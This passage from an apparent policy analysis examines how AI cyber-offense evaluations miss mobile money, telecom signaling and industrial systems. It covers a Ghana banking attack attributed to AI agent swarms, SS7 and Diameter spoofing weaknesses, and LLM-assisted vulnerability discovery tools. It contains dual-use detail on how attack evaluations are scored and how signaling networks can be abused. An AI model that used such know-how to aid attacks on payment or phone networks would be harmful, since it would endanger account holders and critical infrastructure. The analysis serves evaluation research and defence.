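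The company's 22 Atomic Challenges are shorter, and Astra solved 20 of them at least once. Its average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 52% in evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Poor evasion is much less reassuring for a small utility with nobody to read the alerts than for a company that watches its network around the clock.

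Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also lists an external cyber evaluation by Irregular, carried out before the release of Beam, the company's first model with freely downloadable weights. If OpenAI and other developers rely on the same tester, its choice of targets may leave the same gaps in all their evaluations.

### Tests with people

None of the scores above comes from a controlled study of human uplift like RAND's trial. Some publications use the word "uplift" for something easier to measure. Liu, Yu and colleagues assess it by having AI agents attempt CyBench, an established set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, without human participants. They argue that the puzzles match the separate technical skills an attack requires. The agents solved easy and moderately difficult puzzles quickly, but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering.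 These results show which skills a model could offer an attacker, but they don't measure uplift in the usual sense of how much a model improves a person's performance.

Anthropic uses "uplift" in another sense when it concludes that Fable 5.1 provides none over Claude Opus 4.8. This compares two models, and someone who had neither might still gain a lot from both. To test Fable's safeguards, contractors at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. They never got a complete exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions they obtained one with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done as well unaided, but the exercise had no comparison group to confirm this.

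### What the inventory covers

In the table below, "partly tested" means the model worked on a simplified version of the system or a reasonable proxy, and "not reported" means the public descriptions mention no such test. No entry is a direct test.

| Evaluation | Target systems | Mobile money | Signaling | Industrial controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow tasks | 95 puzzles, including web, cryptography and reverse engineering | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
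| The Last Ones | Simulated corporate network | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cooling Tower | Simulated industrial control network | Not reported | Not reported | Partly tested |
| AgentCyberRange | 15 web applications, 8 simulated company networks | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| PACEbench | 32 simulated environments | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
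| ExploitGym | Open-source programs, V8, Linux kernel | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| ExploitBench | V8 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Firefox test | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| OSS-Fuzz test | 228 open-source projects | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| FrontierCyber | Phones, routers, databases, hosted services | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
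| CyScenarioBench | Long attack scenarios on unnamed systems | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Atomic Challenges | 22 short tasks on unnamed systems | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The one exception is "Cooling Tower", AISI's seven-step industrial range. More specialized work outside these evaluations includes the industrial benchmarks PLCBench and CritBench and some research on language models and phone networks.

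A few of the blank entries may slightly understate coverage. Manufacturers build open-source components into many products, so some of the projects in ExploitGym may well run inside telecom or industrial equipment. But a model that exploits such a component has not had to deal with the equipment around it.

The main evaluations are relevant to poorer countries too, because a bank in Kampala or a ministry in Dhaka is likely to use the same browsers, databases and Linux servers as one in London. A model that can break them threatens all three cities. However, the main evaluations do not appear to include certain systems that poorer countries depend on heavily.

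Researchers also do little to track this gap. Liu, Dai and colleagues compare their benchmark with six others by attack stages covered, realism, size and whether the code is open, but not by the kind of system under attack.

### Why mainstream software dominates

Much of the reason for testing on ordinary software is practical. ExploitGym gives the model up to six hours for each task, so the 869 tasks in Anthropic's version could take 217 days if run one after another. With ordinary software, an evaluator can avoid the wait by running hundreds of copies at once, at little cost, and deleting them afterward. An evaluator with a single industrial controller has to reset it between runs and buy another if it breaks. Physical targets are feasible, since Irregular built racks of phones and routers for FrontierCyber, but it reports that they require resets, controlled network connections and monitoring.

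Open source software is also easier to use in evaluations. Anyone can download Linux or V8, build the exact version that contained a known flaw, and publish the result for other researchers to check. An evaluator would normally need the vendor's permission to do the same with a commercial payment platform, and perhaps a phone company's help to set it up realistically.

Evaluators also need to score thousands of attempts without reading each one. ExploitGym uses a secret that changes with every run and can be reached only if the exploit works, so a program can check for success. A second AI agent then checks that the model used the intended flaw. In the tests Anthropic reports, this second agent was the same model as the one being tested, which is a weakness. But this method is still far simpler than scoring an attack on a pump, where somebody has to measure or simulate a physical change,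 or on a payment system, where the evaluator would need realistic accounts and fraud checks.

Existing puzzles and bug reports make mainstream software even easier to test. Siddik lists NYU CTF Bench, which has about 200 puzzles from a hacking competition held between 2016 and 2024, and CyBench, which has 40. For Linux and Chrome, years of public bug reports supply real flaws and the inputs that trigger them. Evaluators have no comparable public collection for most payment platforms. One drawback is that the software that is easiest to test may also be the software best covered in models' training data.

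Evaluators also have a reason besides convenience to test common software. Irregular points out that a flaw in a widely deployed component can affect many systems that use it. An evaluator who can run only one more test, and who wants to know how much damage a model could do worldwide, has a good reason to choose a popular database over a controller found in a few hundred water plants. This argument is weaker as a reason to leave out mobile money, which is also very widely used.

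### What a missing test proves

Some tests are kept secret, so an unreported test may still have taken place. An omission is stronger evidence that no test was run when the report would probably have mentioned one.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has tested its model on signaling, then finds that the developer's report doesn't mention signaling. If the developer would have mentioned such a test 90% of the time, the chance that it ran one falls to about 4%. If it would have done so half the time, the chance falls to 18%. If it would have done so only 10% of the time, as might be the case for a classified test, the chance falls only slightly, to 28%.

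By this standard, some omissions in the table are much stronger evidence than others. ExploitGym's 898 tasks all belong to three published categories, and Liu, Dai and colleagues have released their full dataset, so it is fairly safe to conclude that neither benchmark includes a mobile-money platform. We can't conclude the same about CyScenarioBench, because Irregular names none of its targets, or about FrontierCyber, because Irregular says its published examples are only a subset of the suite. System cards can also be selective. Anthropic writes in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card that it reports four cyber evaluations "in more depth", so there may have been others.

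Irregular also withheld technical details of the flaws that Astra found, because some may still be present in systems that people use. This is a good reason, and it probably applies even more to old telecom and industrial equipment, which operators can be slow to patch. A responsible evaluator that found flaws in such equipment might have to keep them secret for years. The public tests seem to miss this equipment, but a lack of published results is weaker evidence that it hasn't been tested than it would be for other systems.

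The public results on Astra may be incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold, which concerns attacks on hardened targets. But Irregular reports that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI may have relied on other tests, which could have included almost any target, such as a payment system or a power grid.

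Secret tests can still protect people if the developer strengthens its safeguards in response. But Ghana's central bank can't use results it hasn't seen to decide which of its systems to repair first.

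## Mobile money

A mobile-money payment passes through several systems that belong to different companies. AI cyber-offense evaluations have covered software similar to some of these systems, but no public evaluation appears to cover the others.

### From phone to settlement

Suppose Ama, a trader in Kumasi, Ghana, wants to send GH¢200 from her mobile money wallet to her brother Yaw's bank account. To put money in the wallet, she first takes GH¢300 in cash to a shopkeeper who works as a cash agent for her phone company. The shopkeeper keeps the cash and transfers GH¢300 from the shop's electronic balance to hers. This creates no new money, because the phone company must keep enough money in banks to match its customers' electronic balances.

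Ama has a basic phone, so she uses the USSD menu. Her SIM card identifies her to the network, which opens a session that lasts until she finishes or runs out of time. A computer called a USSD gateway relays her choices to the company's wallet platform. The menu runs on the company's computers, and her phone only displays the text. Some companies store the menu on the SIM card instead, and smartphone owners can often use an app that reaches the same platform over the internet.

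Ama enters the amount, Yaw's account details and her PIN. The wallet platform holds the ledger of all customers' balances. It checks her PIN, balance and daily limit, then deducts GH¢200 plus any fee.

The payment now has to reach Yaw's bank. The phone company may send it over a direct link, through a paid intermediary with links to many banks, or through the national payment switch, a central system that routes payments between institutions. In Ghana the switch belongs to Ghana Interbank Payment and Settlement Systems (GhIPSS). The bank adds GH¢200 to Yaw's account, and Ama gets a receipt by text message.

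The phone company still owes the bank GH¢200. Institutions settle such debts in bulk, typically through accounts at the central bank. If the company's customers sent GH¢5 million to the bank's customers that day and received GH¢3 million from them, the company pays the bank only the GH¢2 million difference.

The possible damage depends heavily on which part of this chain is attacked. A thief who learns Ama's PIN threatens one wallet, but an intruder who controls the ledger could threaten every wallet on the platform. If the switch fails, customers keep their balances but can't pay people who use other institutions.

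### Value moved and value at risk

In its *State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2025*, the phone industry's trade association, the GSMA, counted about 108 billion mobile-money transactions worldwide in 2024. They were worth $1.68 trillion, or about $16 each on average. People had registered more than 2 billion accounts, but only about a quarter were active in a given month.

M-Pesa, Kenya's dominant service, moved KSh41.7 trillion in the year to March 2026, roughly $320 billion, or about two and a half times Kenya's annual GDP. No thief could steal that much, because the total counts the same money each time it moves. If Ama pays Yaw GH¢200, Yaw pays it to his landlord and the landlord pays it to a school, the total is GH¢600, but a thief could take only GH¢200.

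The amount a thief could steal depends on the balances held at the time and how quickly the thief can move them. The harm from an outage depends on the value of the payments people can't make. M-Pesa handles about $0.9 billion a day, so a two-week outage would hold up about $12 billion in payments. More than half of that would have to become lost output to reach $6.5 billion, the threshold of 5% of GDP that Ireri and colleagues propose for Kenya. This seems unlikely, because some people would pay in cash or pay late, and many transfers only move money between family members.

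Ghana also relies heavily on mobile money. It had 27.1 million active accounts in October 2026, according to a Radio France Internationale story in allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026). The opposition politician Kojo Oppong Nkrumah told Parliament that mobile-money transactions exceeded GH¢4 trillion in 2025, according to *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman.

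### What security studies found

The best-known security study is *Mo(bile) Money, Mo(bile) Problems*, published by Reaves and colleagues in 2015. They identified 246 mobile-money providers and 46 Android apps. They scanned all 46 apps automatically and analyzed seven by hand, examining how each registered customers, logged them in and sent payments.

The manual analysis found 28 significant vulnerabilities, including poor checks on the server's identity, home-made encryption and leaks of private information. Six of the seven apps failed to protect the integrity of their transactions. The researchers also concluded that the automated scan was unreliable.

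Six out of seven is alarming, but it is weak evidence of how common such flaws were, because Reaves and colleagues chose the seven for variety, not at random. Even a random sample of seven would give a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to nearly 100%. The team repeated and expanded the study a year later and found only marginal improvement.

Castle and colleagues were more optimistic in *Let's Talk Money* (2016). They assessed 197 Android apps, examined 71 products more closely, and interviewed seven developers and designers in Africa and South America. They also found possible openings for attack in many apps, but judged that providers were generally making sensible security decisions and that good practice and updated phone software could fix many of the reported problems.

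The two studies are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. Castle and colleagues examined many more apps than the seven that Reaves and colleagues studied, but in less depth. If automated scans are unreliable, the Reaves study is better evidence of whether serious flaws existed, while the Castle study shows more about usual practice in the industry. The interviews are weaker evidence, since a developer may know good practice but lack the time or authority to follow it.

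Both studies are about a decade old, so neither shows how secure today's apps are. A later and much larger study, *An Empirical Assessment of Security Risks of Global Android Banking Apps* (Chen and colleagues, 2020), found 2,157 weaknesses in 693 banking apps from 83 countries, or about three per app. Its sample consisted of banking apps and included rich countries, so weak financial apps are not limited to mobile money or to poorer countries.

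All three studies mainly examined apps, which Ama doesn't use. In 2015, fewer than one in five known providers had an Android app. Researchers can download an app without anyone's permission, but they need a company's cooperation to test its USSD gateway or ledger. AI evaluators favor open-source software for much the same reason.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has a security framework for digital financial services that extends beyond apps to the customer, the phone, the network, the provider and outside companies with links to the provider. The ITU has also published a guide to testing services that customers reach through USSD or a menu on the SIM card. These documents describe what can go wrong and how to check for it, but they don't estimate how often flaws occur. The testing guide shows that USSD services can be tested, but it's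 written for human security testers, and no AI developer appears to have reported using it.

USSD messages also rely on the phone network, including its signaling, for protection, whereas a well-built app can encrypt a payment all the way to the provider's server.

### Fraud that needs no software flaw

Much mobile-money fraud exploits people and procedures. In SIM-swap fraud, a criminal gets a phone company to move a victim's number to a SIM card the criminal holds. The company mistakes the criminal for the customer, so the fraud may succeed even when the software works as intended. Other criminals deceive customers into sending money or revealing a PIN. Dishonest cash agents can cheat customers face to face, and insiders at a phone company, bank or intermediary can abuse the access they have for their jobs.

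A Kenyan review of 102 computer fraud cases found that mobile money featured in 51 of them. A case can feature mobile money because a thief deceived a wallet's owner or used a wallet to move money stolen elsewhere, so this figure is not a count of successful hacks of mobile-money software. It also doesn't measure what share of mobile-money payments are fraudulent.

The distinction matters for AI evaluations because a model could help with some kinds of fraud more than others. In a made-up set of 100 thefts, 80 involve deception, 15 involve insiders and 5 involve software flaws. If AI doubled the number of thefts through software flaws, the total would rise by 5%. If it increased thefts through deception by only 20%, the total would rise by 16%, and an evaluator who tested only exploits would miss this larger effect.

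However, counting thefts can understate the risk from software attacks. These are rare, but one intrusion into a wallet platform could cost more than thousands of scams against customers, so they may still account for much of the possible damage. Developers therefore have some reason to concentrate on them, but a high score on browser exploits provides almost no evidence about whether a model could persuade a customer to reveal a PIN.

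### The attacks in Ghana

On Friday, November 27, 2026, customers of Access Bank, GCB Bank, First Atlantic Bank and Fidelity Bank reported trouble with mobile banking and USSD services, according to The New Statesman. The problems may have started earlier. One customer told RFI that he had been trying to withdraw cash since Thursday. *Ghana warns of cyberattacks on financial system amid banking disruptions* (Greig, 2026) described week-long outages at dozens of banks.

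The banks did not mention an attack at first. GCB blamed system maintenance, and Fidelity blamed a technical problem. Stanbic told customers that its mobile-money services were unavailable because of maintenance, according to Graphic Online's *Bank of Ghana confirms cyberattack on banks; temporarily limits daily digital withdrawals*.

On Sunday, November 29, the Bank of Ghana, the country's central bank, confirmed that cyberattacks had targeted several sectors, including finance. It temporarily lowered the daily limits on withdrawals from bank accounts and mobile-money wallets, and set daily and monthly limits for cash agents. Anyone who needed to move more had to visit a bank branch, and the central bank told banks to stay open longer. It said there was no indication that anyone had compromised customers' deposits.

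The wallet limits restrict how much a thief can move in a day. They make sense even if the intruders broke into banks, because thieves can move the stolen money out through wallets. The central bank's governor, Johnson Asiama, had warned that funds can pass from a payment company to a bank account or wallet and then into cryptocurrency within a weekend, according to The New Statesman's *Bank of Ghana warns of AI agent swarm cyberattacks on banking services* (2026).

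The attacks came at the end of the month, when many bills are due. With the apps down, people turned to cash, and RFI found long lines and empty cash machines. The customer it interviewed, Koffi Mensah, who usually pays by online transfer, got some cash on his fourth attempt.

On November 30, President John Dramani Mahama ordered a task force to investigate. The Cyber Security Authority chairs it, and its members include representatives of the central bank, GhIPSS, the police and the country's three phone-company wallets, according to a second allAfrica report, *Ghana* (2026). The task force must establish the root causes, the methods and, as far as possible, who was responsible. Its preliminary report is due within seven days of its formation. Opposition politicians also asked for an independent inquiry.

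By December 6 the central bank considered the attacks largely contained, according to The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026).

### What the attackers took

Nobody has published a figure for the money stolen in the November attacks. The agencies did not respond when Greig asked whether the attackers had taken money. An opposition member of Parliament said individuals had reported losses.

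The central bank's assurance about deposits doesn't rule out theft. *Bank of Ghana prioritizes containing AI-powered cyberattacks* (The New Statesman, 2026) quotes Elhanan Owureku Asare, the bank's head of fintech and innovation, who explained on December 3 that the institution bears any loss: "If there's a loss, it's not the customer's loss." A deposit can therefore be safe, in the sense that the customer gets the money back, even if a thief emptied the account. Asare also asked customers to report any unauthorized withdrawals.

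Ghana's losses had risen sharply before the November attacks. The Cyber Security Authority recorded these totals, according to The New Statesman:

| | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 4,604 | 4,938 |
| Losses | GH¢22.5 million | GH¢209.7 million |
| Average loss per incident | about GH¢4,900 | about GH¢42,500 |

Incidents per month rose by about 43%, but the average loss per incident rose almost ninefold. A few very large thefts could produce that pattern, as could better reporting of losses. The loss totals are not limited to mobile money, so they don't show how much wallet holders lost. People moved GH¢4 trillion through mobile money in 2025, or about GH¢3 trillion every nine months. All the recorded cyber losses together equal less than 0.01% of that nine-month figure, but almost any theft would look small beside it, and the comparison leaves out what traders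 lost when the outage kept them from paying suppliers.

### Where the attackers got in

Public accounts differ on which part of the payment chain the attackers entered. In *Ghana Hack Hit Payment Platform, Expert Says*, Diarra (2026) reports that a Ghanaian fraud consultant said they hit a payment platform and not the banks themselves, but that the central bank has not confirmed this. Richard Kumadoe, a cybersecurity expert, told RFI he thought the central bank was probably the main target and that the effects had spread to the commercial banks.

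The central bank suggested alternatives for people who couldn't use mobile or internet banking, transfers between accounts and wallets, instant transfers between banks, or GhQR, Ghana's shared system for payments by QR code. Several of these services connect different institutions, so a problem at a shared link could explain why they failed together. But Greig notes that some apps and internet banking services were going offline as part of the response, so an outage may be the result of defenders disconnecting a system rather than a sign that intruders entered there.

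Press accounts list USSD among the disrupted services, yet the central bank recommended it as an alternative. Both could be right if some banks' USSD menus failed while those of other banks or phone companies worked. There is no good public evidence that the attackers exploited a weakness in USSD itself.

### Whether AI was involved

Much of the coverage attributes the attacks to an "agent swarm", a group of AI agents that divide up an intrusion and share what they learn. The phrase comes from Asiama, who used it at a bankers' dinner on November 28.

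News outlets then gave conflicting accounts of whether the central bank had blamed AI. GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026) presented agent swarms as the cause the central bank had identified. RFI likewise reported that the central bank had confirmed attacks by swarms of AI agents. But The New Statesman wrote on December 1 that the central bank had not confirmed the use of AI. Graphic Online's detailed account of the central bank's November 29 statement mentions cyberattacks but not AI.

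Asare went further than that statement on December 3, when he spoke of AI-powered attacks and said that some institutions had recorded more than 200,000 attempts to enter their systems in a single day. A rate of 200,000 a day is only about 2.3 attempts per second, which ordinary automated tools can easily manage. The number also depends on what counts as an attempt.

Press explanations add little evidence. The New Statesman described how agent swarms work in general and cited earlier incidents elsewhere, neither of which shows what happened in Ghana. It also argued that automated agents were plausible because several services failed within 48 hours, but a fault at a shared payment link or a decision to take services offline could have had the same effect.

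Officials also disagree about how much they know. The communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, told Parliament on December 1 that the authorities knew who was behind the attacks and how they had happened. Two days later, Asare described the attackers as an enemy officials did not know.

AI's role therefore remains unconfirmed. Senior central bank officials have linked the attacks to AI, but no authority has published evidence for it. I expect the attackers used some AI, since the tools are so common, but that would not show that AI made a difference. They might have used a model to write a few scripts that a competent programmer could have written in an afternoon.

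### Which parts evaluators have tested

The gap extends beyond the main evaluations: no public AI evaluation appears to include a USSD gateway, a network of cash agents or a national payment switch. Some of the parts do resemble software that evaluators have tested:

| Part of the service | Closest public tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone app | Puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering; real phones | Reasonable proxy |
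| Web interfaces and servers | Web applications, Linux, databases | Reasonable proxy |
| Company's office network | Simulated company networks | Reasonable proxy |
| Wallet ledger and payment rules | Database software, but not payment rules | Mostly untested |
| Links to banks and the national switch | Ordinary servers, but not the links between institutions | Mostly untested |
| USSD gateway and SIM menu | None found | Not tested |
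| Cash agents | None found | Not tested |

There is a fairly good case that existing evaluations cover mobile money apps by proxy. Reaves and colleagues found faulty encryption and poor checks on servers, and AISI's narrow tasks test the skills needed to find weaknesses of those general kinds. Wallet companies also run web servers and office computers, like other companies.

Coverage of the ledger is harder to judge. A wallet platform may well store its balances in a database like those in Irregular's tests, but the payment program that uses the database can credit the wrong account even when the database works correctly. Finding that kind of mistake requires understanding the company's rules on limits, fees and reversals, which no database test includes.

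Links between institutions add another difficulty because each company sees only part of a payment. In Uganda in October 2020, Stanbic Bank, MTN and Airtel announced that an incident at an outside provider had affected transfers between banks and wallets. Attacking one company's network doesn't necessarily show that a model can understand how several companies' records fit together.

After a customer's choice in a USSD menu passes through the gateway, it may reach an ordinary server that handles it much like a web form. Web tests could then be a fair proxy for that server, though not for the gateway or the SIM menu. Nobody appears to have published a comparison showing how similar USSD servers and web servers are.

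Cash agents are different because the weak point is often a person. An evaluation would have to measure whether a model helps a criminal deceive a shopkeeper or a customer, which requires volunteers as well as a simulated network.

These gaps would matter less if attackers could always get in through the familiar parts. Suppose a model can break into a wallet company through its office network in 30% of attempts. If an untested route succeeds independently in a share *q* of attempts, the chance that at least one of the two works is

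1 − 0.7 × (1 − *q*).

The overall chance that an attack succeeds is 30% if the untested route never works and 65% if it works half the time. If the test result carries over to the real company, the success rate on the familiar route is only a minimum. A low score on office networks would therefore not be a good reason to think that mobile money is safe.

Ghana's task force could help show which gaps matter most by finding out how the attackers got in. Existing evaluations already test some of the skills needed to enter through ordinary bank servers, but AI developers have published almost no results for payment platforms or the links between institutions.

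## Telecom signaling networks

Mobile-money services depend on the phone network to carry USSD menus, receipts and the login codes that some banks send by text. The network depends on signaling, and SS7, the older form of signaling, dates from a time when a small group of phone companies could trust one another.

### How a network finds a phone

Suppose Yaw flies from Accra to Nairobi and turns on his phone. The Kenyan network has no record of him, so it contacts his phone company in Ghana, which keeps a database of its subscribers. The Ghanaian company confirms he is a customer, supplies what the Kenyan network needs to check his SIM card, and lists the services he can use. It also records which network is now serving him.

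When Ama texts Yaw from Kumasi, her message goes to a computer that stores and forwards texts. The computer looks up his location in the database, then passes the text to the Kenyan network, which finds his phone and delivers it.

Roaming works only if the Ghanaian company answers questions about its customers from companies abroad. *Bad Connection* (Miller and Lange, 2026), an investigation by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, reports that more than a thousand operators are connected. SS7's designers expected a much smaller group, so they included no way to check who had sent a message. SS7 also doesn't encrypt messages or check whether they were changed in transit.

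A request with a false origin therefore looks much like a genuine one. A dishonest sender could use such a request to locate a subscriber, redirect traffic or cut off service. A software update can't simply fix the problem, because the equipment is following the standard.

### What Diameter changed

Diameter, SS7's successor in 4G networks, supports encryption and lets operators' networks authenticate one another. But Miller and Lange report that operators have largely left these protections unused and still trust each other's messages much as they did with SS7. As a result, 4G networks remain open to many of the same kinds of tracking. Most 5G networks also use Diameter for roaming.

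An operator therefore doesn't automatically remove the weakness by replacing its 3G equipment. It also can't encrypt a link on its own, because the company at the other end has to use encryption too.

A traveling phone also often registers with a 3G and a 4G network at once so it can fall back on 3G. Defenses that monitor SS7 and Diameter separately can miss an attack that uses both.

### Where the older networks remain

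GSMA's *The Mobile Economy Africa 2025* (2025) gives the share of mobile connections on each network generation in 2024. The figures leave out connected machines such as smart meters.

| Region | 2G | 3G | 2G and 3G together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 15% | 37% | 52% |
| Eurasia | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| Latin America | 3% | 21% | 24% |
| Asia Pacific | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Europe | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| North America | – | – | about 1% |

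These regions are a rough guide to income. The Asia Pacific figure, for example, averages Japan and Australia with much poorer countries.

The GSMA expects 2G to fall to 4% of African connections by 2030 and 3G to 21%, together a quarter of the total. Worldwide, it forecasts 1% for 2G and 5% for 3G in the same year (*The Mobile Economy 2026*, 2026). Ericsson (2025) expects 3G to disappear faster than 2G, at a pace that varies by country and operator.

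These percentages count customers' connections, but a network may need SS7 long after most of its customers have moved to 4G. Miller and Lange say SS7 still has a critical role in international roaming, text messages and emergency services. So a European operator with few 3G customers may still run it. In 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission began investigating weaknesses in both SS7 and Diameter, according to CyberScoop, a security news site.

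### Documented abuse

Miller and Lange traced two surveillance campaigns with the help of companies that monitor or carry signaling. In the first, somebody spent about four hours in November 2024 trying to locate a well-known company executive through 3G and 4G networks. The second, in early 2025, combined signaling with a hidden text message aimed at the target's SIM card. Firewall records linked the group behind the second campaign to more than 15,700 attempts to track phones, going back to October 2022.

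The campaigns used the network identities of operators in many countries, including Switzerland, the UK, Cambodia, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda. This doesn't show that those operators took part, because outsiders can send messages under an operator's identity. In *Questions regarding Citizen Lab Report*, Nagar (2026) wrote on behalf of 019 Mobile, an Israeli operator named in the report, that the company could not attribute the traffic to its own infrastructure on the information provided. Miller and Lange replied that the company's response did not alter their conclusions.

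Citizen Lab's researchers do not name who ran the tracking campaigns, but they suspect commercial surveillance companies that work for governments. The question-and-answer page for their report, *Bad Connection* (2026), says such campaigns usually target prominent people and that the researchers have not found any ordinary users being tracked.

That is only partly reassuring, because much of the evidence comes from the logs of signaling firewalls, which some operators don't have. Victims on poorly equipped networks may therefore be missing from the evidence, much as companies that can't afford outside investigators are probably missing from Mandiant's breach records. The 15,700 figure also counts attempts, so it doesn't show how often the attackers found the phone.

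Both campaigns sought people's locations, so they provide little evidence about theft. The risk to payments is still plausible, because someone who can redirect a customer's texts may receive their login codes.

### How operators defend themselves

After the press reported SS7 tracking and the GSMA issued guidance, operators began to install firewalls that screen signaling from abroad. They later added firewalls for Diameter. Screening is hard because operators still have to answer genuine requests. For example, a Kenyan network's request about a Ghanaian subscriber is suspicious while the subscriber is in Ghana but routine after they land in Nairobi.

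Miller and Lange cite industry surveys that found slow deployment and limited protection against attacks that combine 3G and 4G. They add that operators with firewalls often don't enforce the rules adequately. They also found that the companies that carry signaling between operators screen it poorly, so an operator's safety depends partly on businesses it doesn't control.

The GSMA's July 2025 survey gives a more favorable picture of operators' overall security. More than 90% of operators said they used several layers of defense, and more than 80% had plans for responding to incidents. But fewer than 40% actively hunted for intruders that their usual monitoring may have missed. Most had not adopted "zero trust", in which a system keeps verifying users and devices even inside its own network, a safeguard that SS7 largely lacks.

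These are operators' self-reports, and they don't show what share of false signaling messages a typical operator blocks. A company could have several layers of defense around its office computers but a badly configured signaling firewall.

The GSMA reports that operators also face a persistent shortage of network-security specialists, because they have to maintain aging systems while learning to protect new ones. The shortage is probably worse in poorer countries, where operators will keep the old systems for longer and may struggle to match the salaries that specialists can earn abroad.

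### Language models that look for flaws

Two research teams have recently used language models to find weaknesses in phone networks. In *When Core-Network Elements Become Reachable*, Yi, Han and colleagues (2026) built a system called LENS to find which fields in Diameter protocol messages an attacker could fill with harmful values. Checking every field by hand is impractical because there are hundreds of them, and the rules for how networks use them are scattered across long technical standards.

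Language models failed on more than half of the preliminary cases when simply asked whether a field was exploitable. Some answers relied on attacker powers that an expert would have ruled out. Others did not account for what the network would do with the value later. LENS gives the models guidance drawn from experts' earlier analyses, along with the relevant evidence from the standards.

The team tested LENS with four language models on fields that people had already labeled. On average it found 94% to 98% of the exploitable fields, depending on the model. Of the fields it flagged, 79% to 89% were exploitable.

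LENS then analyzed 766 message fields in two parts of the 4G system and classified 204 of them, or 27%, as exploitable. Nobody had previously reported 196 of these. The result assumes that an attacker can reach the equipment from a public network and that the connection is unencrypted. Operators and equipment makers told the researchers that neither condition is uncommon. The 27% is a share of message fields, not of phone networks that an attacker could break into.

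Yi and colleagues also tested the suspected weaknesses on core-network software in a controlled environment and found 95 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 17 in open-source software and 78 in commercial products. Some of these could let an attacker track subscribers or cut off their service. This is stronger evidence than the 27%, because it comes from working software as well as from the standards. They kept the operators and vendors they consulted anonymous.

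The other study, *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, July 2026), started with 22 known security problems in two open-source programs that run the core of a phone network. In every case, one component had trusted another too readily. In 12 cases it failed to check that a message was complete and well formed, in 8 that the contents made sense, and in 2 that the system had enough resources to do what the message asked.

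The team then built iFinder, a group of AI agents that look for similar errors elsewhere. The agents compare each suspected flaw with the technical standards and the rest of the program, since another component may already carry out the missing check. They then test the flaw on a simulated network. iFinder found 84 previously unknown vulnerabilities across seven open-source programs. Developers have confirmed 83 of them, and 81 are listed in the public catalog of known flaws.

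Lin and colleagues also tested two commercial 5G systems and found that both had a flaw that could let an attacker hijack a customer's session. One vendor has fixed it, and the other is working on a fix. The 84 flaws are in protocols other than SS7 and Diameter, but they come from a similar assumption, that anyone who can send a message inside the network can be trusted.

### Why these results don't measure uplift

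Neither study shows how much a language model would help an attacker. The people using the models were specialists who chose the problem, designed the system around the models and set up the test networks. LENS also incorporates expert analyses. An attacker with an ordinary chatbot would have none of this expert support, and might do no better than the models that failed on more than half of the preliminary cases.

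The LENS team found 95 vulnerabilities, but that count doesn't measure how much the language models contributed. If the team would have found 60 of them in the same time without the models, the models added 35. If it would have found only 5, they added 90. Neither figure would measure what a novice could do with LENS. A novice might find nothing because they couldn't set up the software or tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

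Finding a flaw is also only one part of an attack. Both teams assumed that the attacker could already reach the equipment, and neither faced defenders trying to stop the attack. Their work can make networks safer too, as it did when a vendor fixed the hijacking flaw.

The studies do weaken one reason for complacency, the idea that phone networks are too obscure for language models to understand. With skilled users, models can clearly do useful work on these networks.

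### Access or knowledge

The best reason to expect little uplift is that most people can't send signaling messages to foreign operators. The network is private, and a chatbot that explains SS7 doesn't give the user access to it. Miller and Lange say that attacks at scale require privileged access, specialized tools and deep engineering expertise, which only a fairly small number of well-funded groups have. Surveillance companies with access already employ engineers, so a model might save them time without letting them do anything new.

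But a lack of knowledge may also have protected these networks. In Citizen Lab's *Researchers Uncover Espionage in Mobile Networks* (2026), Lange calls the mobile network "highly opaque and extremely complex." Yi and colleagues say that much of the experts' skill is hard to write down. Yet LENS captured enough of it to judge 84% to 92% of its labeled fields correctly. That accuracy can be compared only roughly with the failure rate in the preliminary trials, but it suggests that guidance prepared once can replace some expertise that takes years to acquire.

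Even if access is the main barrier for nearly everyone, a model could increase the number of capable attackers several times over. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 groups want to abuse signaling, but only 20 have access, and the other 980 can't attack even with a model's help. If 15 of the 20 already have the necessary expertise, a model that supplies it to everyone raises the number of capable groups by a third, to 20. If only 4 have it, the number rises fivefold.

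The disagreement therefore depends on how many ill-intentioned people have access but lack expertise, and nobody seems to have a good estimate. Phone companies have access, but so do other businesses that connect to the signaling network to provide legitimate services, though most of these presumably have no wish to attack it.

Access may also become less of a barrier. Lin and colleagues warn that phone companies are moving core systems from isolated equipment to shared cloud computers, where configuration mistakes can expose them. If 40 of the 1,000 groups had access and a fifth of those had the expertise, 8 could attack without a model and 40 with one. Wider access would then double the number of groups that could attack only with a model. The move to the cloud may matter less, for now, to an operator that still runs old equipment in its own building.

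The access argument seems right for a novice with no connection, and the uplift there is probably close to zero. It is much less convincing for a group that has a connection but can't afford a team of telecom engineers.

### What evaluators have tested

None of the twelve evaluations listed earlier reports a test on signaling networks. Even the step from a phone company's office computers to its signaling system is untested.

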